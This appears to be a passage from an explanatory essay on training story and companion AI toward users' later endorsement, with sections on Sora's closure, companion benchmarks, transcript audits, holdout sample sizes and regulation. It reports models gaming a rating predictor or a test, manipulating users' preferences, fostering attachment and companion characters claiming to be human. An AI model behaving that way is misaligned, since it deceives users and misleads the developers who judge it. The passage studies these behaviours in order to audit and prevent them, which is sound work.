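A developer can ask readers what they want from an evening instead of guessing. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose among three modes of interaction, called concierge, collaborator and coach, and having the model openly justify any pushback. They also want training to reward lasting progress towards users' goals and reduced regret.

In a story app, a concierge mode might write whatever the reader asks for, a collaborator mode might suggest that the brother's death would work better after the cellar is open, and a coach mode might help the reader keep to a plan of one chapter a night. The developer could use the same reward formula for all three, with a different weight w for each. If w is 0.1 in concierge mode, the cliffhanger scores 0.76 and the resting point scores 0.7. If w is 0.6 in coach mode, the cliffhanger's score drops to 0.56 and the resting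 point's stays at 0.7.

Readers can also set their own limits, so that the model doesn't have to predict what they will endorse later. If a reader says at ten o'clock that they want to stop at midnight, the model can place the resting point there. This answers much of the earlier objection about paternalism, because the reader chose the goal.

The reader's plan may still conflict with a later request, such as one for another chapter at midnight. The developer can also let readers decide beforehand which should take priority. One reader might choose a reminder, another a two-minute wait, and another a firm stop. The app should ask every reader to choose when they start using it.

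### When the model exploits the predictor

When a model is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise predicted reader ratings, it learns to write whatever the predictor scores highly, including chapters the predictor overrates. Suppose readers later gave higher ratings to reading sessions in which the characters went to bed, because those scenes came at the end of a satisfying episode. The model may then put the characters to bed every few pages, which would raise the predicted ratings but not the real ones.

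Sigerson and colleagues report a similar risk with notifications. A company might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did when people came back unprompted.

This problem has reasonable remedies. The drift penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of chapters on which the predictor was accurate. Combining several signals makes it harder to raise the score by changing one superficial feature. Most importantly, the developer can detect when the predictor has stopped working by collecting fresh ratings after every round of training. Asking an independent sample a differently worded question also helps, because the model has had no chance to adapt to it.

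### When the model changes what people approve of

Collecting new ratings doesn't help if the model has changed the readers who give them. If a character keeps telling a reader that sleep is for dull people, the reader may eventually be sincerely glad to stay up until 2 a.m.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their models, how a person judges outcomes can change, including through the AI's actions. One example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. He would score exposure at −100 now and +100 after coming to believe them.

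If the AI maximises Bob's judgement at each moment, three exposures score −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so converting him produces a net gain by the third exposure. If it maximises his final judgement, the converted Bob scores every exposure at +100, including the first, so converting him produces a net gain immediately. A delayed rating is a final judgement of this kind, so training on later endorsement can reward manipulation even more strongly than training on momentary reactions does.

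Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Five differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | The AI ignores good reasons they later find for changing their mind |
| The person at each moment | Converting them pays off if it makes them easier to please for long enough |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if they end up approving |
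| The person they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| Every version of the person | Often, only doing nothing satisfies them all |

The other three approaches have the AI avoid any influence, ignore the future, or serve the version of the person that the developer considers authoritative. They tend to make the AI too cautious, less capable, or dependent on the developer's choice.

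Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that optimises one chapter at a time can't spend months persuading the reader, but it may favour clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. An AI that plans further ahead can take that loss into account, but it also has time to change the reader.

A developer can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by asking new readers how they would feel if in six months they were reading until 2 a.m. every night and were glad of it. Some would be delighted and others horrified. If neither new readers nor former ones approve of a change in current readers' habits, the developer should not train on current readers' approval. This rule would sometimes reject a change for the better, such as a reader's growing love of tragedy, but Carroll and colleagues give good reason to doubt that any rule could avoid both rejecting good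 changes and accepting bad ones.

### When an average hides different readers

The cliffhanger's later score of 0.4 is an average. It could come from 40% of readers who score it 0.85 and 60% who score it 0.1. Suppose everyone scores the resting point 0.7 and the developer weights the two ratings equally. The cliffhanger's combined score is then 0.825 for the readers who like it and 0.45 for the others. A model that writes resting points for everyone would be right for the majority but give the other 40% a worse story.

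The usual remedy is to predict each reader's rating separately, using their past answers and the mode they have chosen. When each reader has given only a few answers, the developer also has to use answers from similar readers, so predictions for somebody with unusual tastes will be poor at first.

Personalisation also makes manipulation easier. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to pick out the 2% of simulated users who would reward harmful replies. A developer should therefore rely mainly on preferences that readers have stated, and check results separately for heavy users and for people who say they are lonely. These checks will miss any vulnerable group the developer hasn't thought of.

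### When the stories become dull

Users seldom regret a cautious chapter, so a model trained to avoid regret may end every chapter with the characters safe in bed and never write the brother's death.

Developers can partly remedy this by rewarding strong approval as well as penalising regret. Suppose 80% of readers are mildly glad of a calm chapter and the rest don't mind it. The chapter in which the brother dies leaves 45% very glad, 30% regretful and 25% indifferent. A model trained only to minimise regret would choose the calm chapter. If the developer counts mild gladness as 1 point, great gladness as 3 and regret as −1, the calm chapter averages 0.8 and the death chapter averages 1.05. The point values are a matter of judgement, but some such scale is necessary if the model is ever to choose a risky chapter.

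The reward model must also take recent chapters into account. A calm ending may score 0.7 on its own but be tedious the thirtieth time in a row. The drift penalty helps here too, because it preserves some of the original model's variety.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that recommending the most valuable item each time may not give people the most value overall if those items don't draw them back. If a superb but demanding story is worth 9 points an evening and someone reads it once a week, they get 9 points a week. A story worth 7 points that they read three times a week gives them 21. Making people want more can therefore serve them, although Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company that only maximises visits could do so by appealing to impulse alone. Comparing weekly totals also requires subtracting the value of what the reader would otherwise have done with those evenings. If that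 was worth 6 points an evening, each story adds 3 points a week.

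## Auditing whether a product serves its users

A developer can collect delayed ratings and train on them, but without an audit, outsiders have to take the developer's word that this improved the product. OpenAI once set itself a public test of this kind for Sora, a video app.

### The Sora promise

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos and watching other people's in a personalised feed, in the United States and Canada. Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. He promised that OpenAI would make significant changes if they didn't, and would close Sora if it couldn't fix the problem. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) added that the app would periodically poll users on their wellbeing and that the company wasn't optimising for time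 spent in the feed.

The standard is demanding because it compares life with the product to life without it, but it doesn't define a user. Suppose 1,000 people join an app and 400 are still active after six months. If 280 of the people who stayed and 120 of the 600 who left feel better off, the app passes when only current users are counted, because 70% of them feel better off. It fails when everyone who joined is counted, because the share drops to 40%. Since the standard requires only that most users be better off, an app can also pass when 51% are slightly better off and 49% are much worse off.

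OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the signals that could influence what each person saw. They included the user's posts, likes, comments and remixes, the accounts they followed, and their ChatGPT history unless they switched that off. Other signals were each video's views and likes, its author's follower count, and requests to see less of something. The list includes neither delayed ratings nor answers to wellbeing polls. It may be incomplete, and OpenAI could have used the polls to judge the app as a whole instead of ranking videos. But the ranking it describes relied on engagement and instant reactions, so the six-month question could only have worked as a separate check.

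### Why Sora closed

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, six days before any member of the public could have used the app for six months. The app stayed open until 26 April, so the company still had time to ask its earliest users. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) and other reports of the closure don't mention any answers, and it is unclear whether OpenAI asked anyone.

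OpenAI's stated reasons for shutting down Sora were mostly about computing power. The company cited growing demand for compute in a statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also blamed a lack of compute, according to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. In an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, Altman said he needed the capacity for automated researchers and companies.

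Some coverage gives a more flattering explanation. *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026) says Altman closed the app to avoid the addictive features that would have made it commercially viable, but doesn't quote him saying so. The headline of *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) makes a similar claim, but the article's summary says Sora consumed too much compute.

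The closest thing to evidence that worry about engagement contributed to Sora's closure is a remark by Altman, published by iHeartMedia (2026). He said that moving Sora into ChatGPT would have created incentives to make competitive choices that OpenAI preferred to avoid. Worry about engagement may have helped rule out that way of keeping Sora going, but The Decoder reports an internal memo that gave a shortage of compute as the reason for ruling it out.

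The Decoder also recalls Altman's promise and infers that the app's failure to keep growing was probably the deciding factor. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, and Çelebi reports that users dropped from one million to under 500,000 while the app cost about $1 million a day to run. But Altman didn't promise to act on falling use. Someone can make ten silly videos with friends, get bored, and still be glad six months later that they made them. Although there is good evidence that Sora was expensive and losing users, we have no evidence that its users regretted using it.

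OpenAI may get another chance to run the test. *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, in The Information, reports that the company intends to bring Sora back.

### Scripted tests of the model

The cheapest audit is a scripted test, in which an auditor sends a model a fixed set of prompts and scores its replies. Anyone with access to the model can run the test, even before release, and can use the same prompts to compare models.

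*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test chatbots for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, such as flattery and attempts to keep the user attached to the chatbot. Other language models score the responses. Across the 14 models tested, the targeted behaviour appeared in 48% of cases on average.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is more relevant to companion apps. Its 368 prompts cover 31 ways in which people treat chatbots as companions, and scorers judge whether each reply encourages companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. All the models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

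HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in 2025, tests each model on about 800 scenarios under three sets of instructions: the default, instructions to prioritise the user's wellbeing, and instructions to disregard it. Most of the models became harmful when told to disregard wellbeing. An entertainment company usually rents a general model and writes its own instructions, so a good score under the default settings is weak evidence of how the company's app will behave.

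In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of difficult conversations, compared with 50% for its predecessor. OpenAI chose the conversations, the desired behaviour and the scoring method, so the figures are better evidence of a change between versions than of how much reliance is acceptable.

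Scripted tests can mistake a fictional character's dialogue for manipulation of the reader. If the brother in the midnight story begs the heroine not to leave him alone with whatever is in the cellar, a scorer looking for attempts to retain the user might count this against the model, although the reader asked for a frightened brother. The same words would be manipulative if the reader had just typed that they were going to bed. A benchmark for entertainment would need both versions of the scene and should penalise only the second.

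A model can also pass a test and still misbehave in use. If it never misbehaves in 110 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 2.7% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence). In an app with a million conversations a day, that would be 27,000 of them. Developers can also train on prompts like those in the test, and experiments by Kutasov and colleagues showed that this can improve a score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

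### What companions do in real conversations

An auditor with transcripts can see how a chatbot treats people over weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 47,000 turns of conversation with three systems to determine how each responds when a user is vulnerable.

Users of Character.AI and Replika donated some of the transcripts. The rest came from a study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. The researchers sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress about an outside event, internal distress or asking for help. They sorted each chatbot reply into one of seven types, such as giving advice, asking a follow-up question or agreeing with a belief.

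A language model did most of this sorting. On a sample of 600 labels, its labels agreed with those of two researchers about as well as the researchers' labels agreed with each other. The model's agreement with the two researchers was 0.70 and 0.59, and their agreement with each other was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Chu and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour, while the inverse method starts with behaviour and estimates the reward that would best explain it. The result is a policy, π, which gives the probability of each response, a, to a user in state s:

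π(a | s) is proportional to e^Q(s, a)

Q is the estimated long-run value of a response in a given state. If asking a question has a Q one point higher than giving advice, the chatbot is about 2.7 times as likely to ask as to advise. The estimate describes what the chatbot tends to do, and can't show what its developer trained it for. Overall, the policies predicted unseen conversations about as well as a simple count of how often each response followed each state. They did better for rare states, which had few examples to count.

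When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give practical support than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the transcripts covered 112 different characters. These differences partly reflect how the researchers obtained the data, since GPT-4.1's users were study participants, while users of the other two had chosen their companions.

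GPT-4.1 became less likely over time to respond to internal distress with a follow-up question. The probability fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Responses that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week, but only 8% of that rise was real disagreement with the user. The mix of user states stayed stable, so the drift doesn't seem to come from people raising different kinds of problem, though what they said within each category may have changed. A test that used one fresh conversation per prompt would not have detected these changes.

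Chu and colleagues also found signs that GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness. When these users described distress about an outside event, the model was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question than it was with other users. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because some groups were small.

The paper treats the decline in the chatbot's questions as a failure to engage with people who need it. That may be right, but nobody asked the participants for their view. Someone who has explained their divorce three times may be relieved when the chatbot stops asking about it. An audit of conversations can show that the chatbot's behaviour has changed, but judging whether the change is good requires either a clinical standard or the user's own later view.

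The study also provides little direct evidence about entertainment, because the researchers removed role-play that had no connection to the user's real identity. However, the method would adapt well to entertainment. For the midnight story, the states could include the reader asking for another chapter, sending shorter messages and saying goodnight. The responses could include letting the reader go, adding a new hook and having the brother sound hurt. An auditor could then compare how likely a hook is to follow a goodnight in a reader's first week and in their tenth.

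When real transcripts aren't available, auditors can simulate users, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they had GPT-4o say goodbye to six companion apps. Simulation lets auditors test every app with the same user, but a simulated user doesn't get tired or grow fond of a character, so weeks of simulated use may not resemble real use.

### Holdouts with delayed ratings

To find out whether a change serves users by their own later judgement, a developer needs a holdout group of randomly chosen users who don't get the change. Weeks after everyone else gets it, the developer asks both groups whether their time with the app was worth it.

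The earlier rule of thumb for group sizes has a version for percentages, in which p is the share who currently endorse the product and d is the smallest difference worth detecting:

respondents per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Suppose about 70% of readers say the story was worth their time, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 75%. The formula gives 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05², or roughly 1,350 respondents in each group, while a fuller calculation gives about 1,250. If the survey results with 1,350 per group are exactly 70% and 75%, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points.

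Smaller differences quickly become expensive, and the developer has to invite far more people than will answer:

| Rise from 70% | Respondents per group | Invitations per group if 30% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 340 | 1,100 |
| 5 points | 1,350 | 4,500 |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 28,000 |
| 1 point | 33,600 | 112,000 |

A large app can detect any of these, while a small studio may be able to detect only the first two. The groups can differ in size. If the developer withholds the change from only 5% of users, about 710 respondents from that group and 13,400 from everyone else give the same precision as two groups of 1,350. This suits a company that is reluctant to withhold an improvement from half its customers.

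An overall rise can conceal harm to heavy users, so the audit should report their answers separately. If they make up 2% of readers, a random sample would need 67,500 respondents per group to include 1,350 heavy users. Sampling heavy users at a higher rate would require far fewer respondents. The auditor should also define heavy users by their use before the experiment, since the new version may turn light users into heavy ones.

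Comparing two versions of an app can't show that either is better than no app. To test that, the developer has to withhold the whole product from some people for a while. OpenAI could have done this with Sora, which let people in by invitation, by choosing at random who got in first and using those still waiting as a comparison group.

People without the app can't say whether they are glad of it, so an experiment comparing them with users would have to rely on general measures such as wellbeing, which require larger groups. Sora's invitations were also meant to bring friends in together, so OpenAI would have had to randomise whole groups of friends. Because friends tend to resemble each other, this would have required an even larger sample. The same design, restricted to verified adults, would suit the long-term research that OpenAI said it wanted before deciding on ChatGPT's adult mode.

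A company that runs ten holdout experiments and publishes only the most favorable result has shown very little. To make its results credible, it should register the question, the survey date and the groups with an independent party in advance. It should also include in the results everyone it assigned to a group, even people who have since deleted the app.

### What the law requires

Most of the rules that affect companion and entertainment AI concern disclosure, crises and minors:

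| Rule | Status | Main duties | Closest it comes to later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclose that a companion is AI if someone might be misled; publish a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Nothing |
| China's rules on humanlike AI services | Draft published in December 2025 | Disclose that the service is AI; remind users to pause after two hours; make it easy to leave; intervene in crises | Providers must not aim to make users dependent, and must assess dependence |
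| EU AI Act | Ban on manipulation since February 2025; disclosure duty due from August 2026 | Avoid manipulative techniques that cause significant harm; disclose AI | The ban covers decisions people would not otherwise have made |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force; preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks, including risks to wellbeing | The Commission objects to addictive design |
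| UK Online Safety Act | In force; guidance on chatbots since December 2025 | Protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content | Nothing |

None of these rules requires a company to ask adults whether they are glad they used a product.

California came closer in an early draft of SB 243, which would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and features that encourage more use. Legislators removed that part before the governor signed the bill in October 2025. The final law also exempts video game characters that can only talk about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or sex. A conventional shopkeeper in a fantasy game would be exempt, but the midnight narrator, who will talk about anything, probably wouldn't.

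The Chinese draft went furthest towards regulating a product's aims, by prohibiting providers from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence. But a provider could satisfy a rule against dependence and still write stories that nobody was glad to have read, so such a rule does not ensure that users endorse the product.

The European Commission's preliminary view was that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breach the Digital Services Act. A final decision confirming this would matter for apps with a public feed, like Sora, but a story generator that never shows one user's work to another probably falls outside the Act's rules for platforms. The Commission also planned to propose, in the second half of 2026, a Digital Fairness Act that could address manipulative design in consumer products more generally.

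The AI Act's ban applies to any AI system, but its threshold of significant harm is high, and being tired one morning doesn't meet it. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* argues that the Act fits companion AI badly because the harm develops gradually within a relationship, often unintentionally. Six months of slightly worse evenings is that kind of harm, and it would be hard to trace to one deceptive reply.

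In Britain, whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on features that have little to do with its effect on users. According to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornographic content. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published guidance on applicability of Online Safety Act* dates Ofcom's guidance to 18 December 2025. A private ghost-story app would meet all three conditions and so fall outside the Act, even if it kept users up late.

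Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published on 24 November, brings together a discussion paper and research on how people in Britain use AI companions and what that could mean for online safety. The discussion paper creates no duties. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a seven-week consultation, opened on 8 December, on bringing more chatbots under the law. Its proposals concern illegal content, so they wouldn't cover regret about lawful entertainment.

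Some critics think lawmakers are regulating the wrong features. A Tech Policy Press article argues that an age limit on features designed for sexually explicit interaction would miss general assistants that people use as companions. It attributes the core of the harm to designs that suggest the AI is a person, cultivate a relationship and prolong use. This is a fair point for adults, since an erotic story with a clear ending may leave someone happier than a nonsexual companion that acts hurt whenever they leave. Minors still need protection from both sexually explicit features and these designs.

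Disclosure rules can also clash with fiction. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companions whether they were human. A time traveller on Character.AI replied, "Yes, I am", and an Oscar Wilde character said he was quite human. Users who know they are talking to a fictional Wilde may enjoy that answer, and a permanent label outside the story would inform them without spoiling it. A user who sincerely asks should get a truthful reply, even if the character has to step out of the story. Neither the label nor the reply would reveal whether the company trains the character to keep people talking.

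### The privacy objection

An audit of erotica or companionship products could do harm, because it creates records of what people read, how they felt about it and whether they regretted it. Transcripts are the most sensitive of these records. Chu and colleagues worked with transcripts stripped of identifying details, paraphrased any excerpts and didn't release the originals. They also warn that a company could use findings about how chatbots treat vulnerable people to target those people for engagement.

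Holdouts need much less information. An auditor can compare two versions using only each person's group and a yes or no, without seeing a single story. For embarrassing questions, the survey can protect even the yes or no. Each reader privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual's "yes" means, but the auditor can still estimate the true share:

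true share = 2 × (share answering yes − 0.5)

If 85% answer yes, about 70% endorse the product. The coin protects respondents but adds noise, so detecting the same 5-point rise takes about 3,300 people per group instead of 1,350. The method also prevents the auditor from asking individuals why they answered as they did.

Deleting user data protects privacy, but it can make a later audit impossible. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company will permanently delete data associated with people's use of Sora after any final export period. Nobody could then draw a fair sample of everyone who used the app unless OpenAI had asked some of them for permission to stay in touch. A company that makes a six-month promise should ask for that permission on the first day.

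### Should regulators judge taste?

If the law required entertainment to have its users' later endorsement, officials would have to decide what share of users must endorse it. A 50% threshold could shut down a horror app that 40% of its users treasure and the rest merely find unpleasant. Cautious companies would make bland stories to meet the threshold. Such a law might be unconstitutional in the United States, because the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that video games are protected speech and struck down a California ban on selling violent ones to minors.

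Altman wrote that if users truly wanted to scroll and be angry, Sora would help them, because OpenAI didn't want to be paternalistic about what counts as time well spent. An endorsement survey respects that concern, since users apply their own standards and no official has to read the stories. But whoever writes the survey question can still influence an app's pass rate through the wording, and readers' shame about a genre can change it too.

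A regulator could avoid most of the difficulty by requiring large companies to publish their results but not to reach a particular score. It would set the survey's wording, the delay before users are asked, and the rule for counting people who have left. Users, journalists and competitors could then judge the results themselves. Small developers could be exempt, since few could recruit 1,350 respondents per group. A horror app could publish its score of 40% with an explanation that it isn't for everyone, and people who like being frightened could disregard the score.
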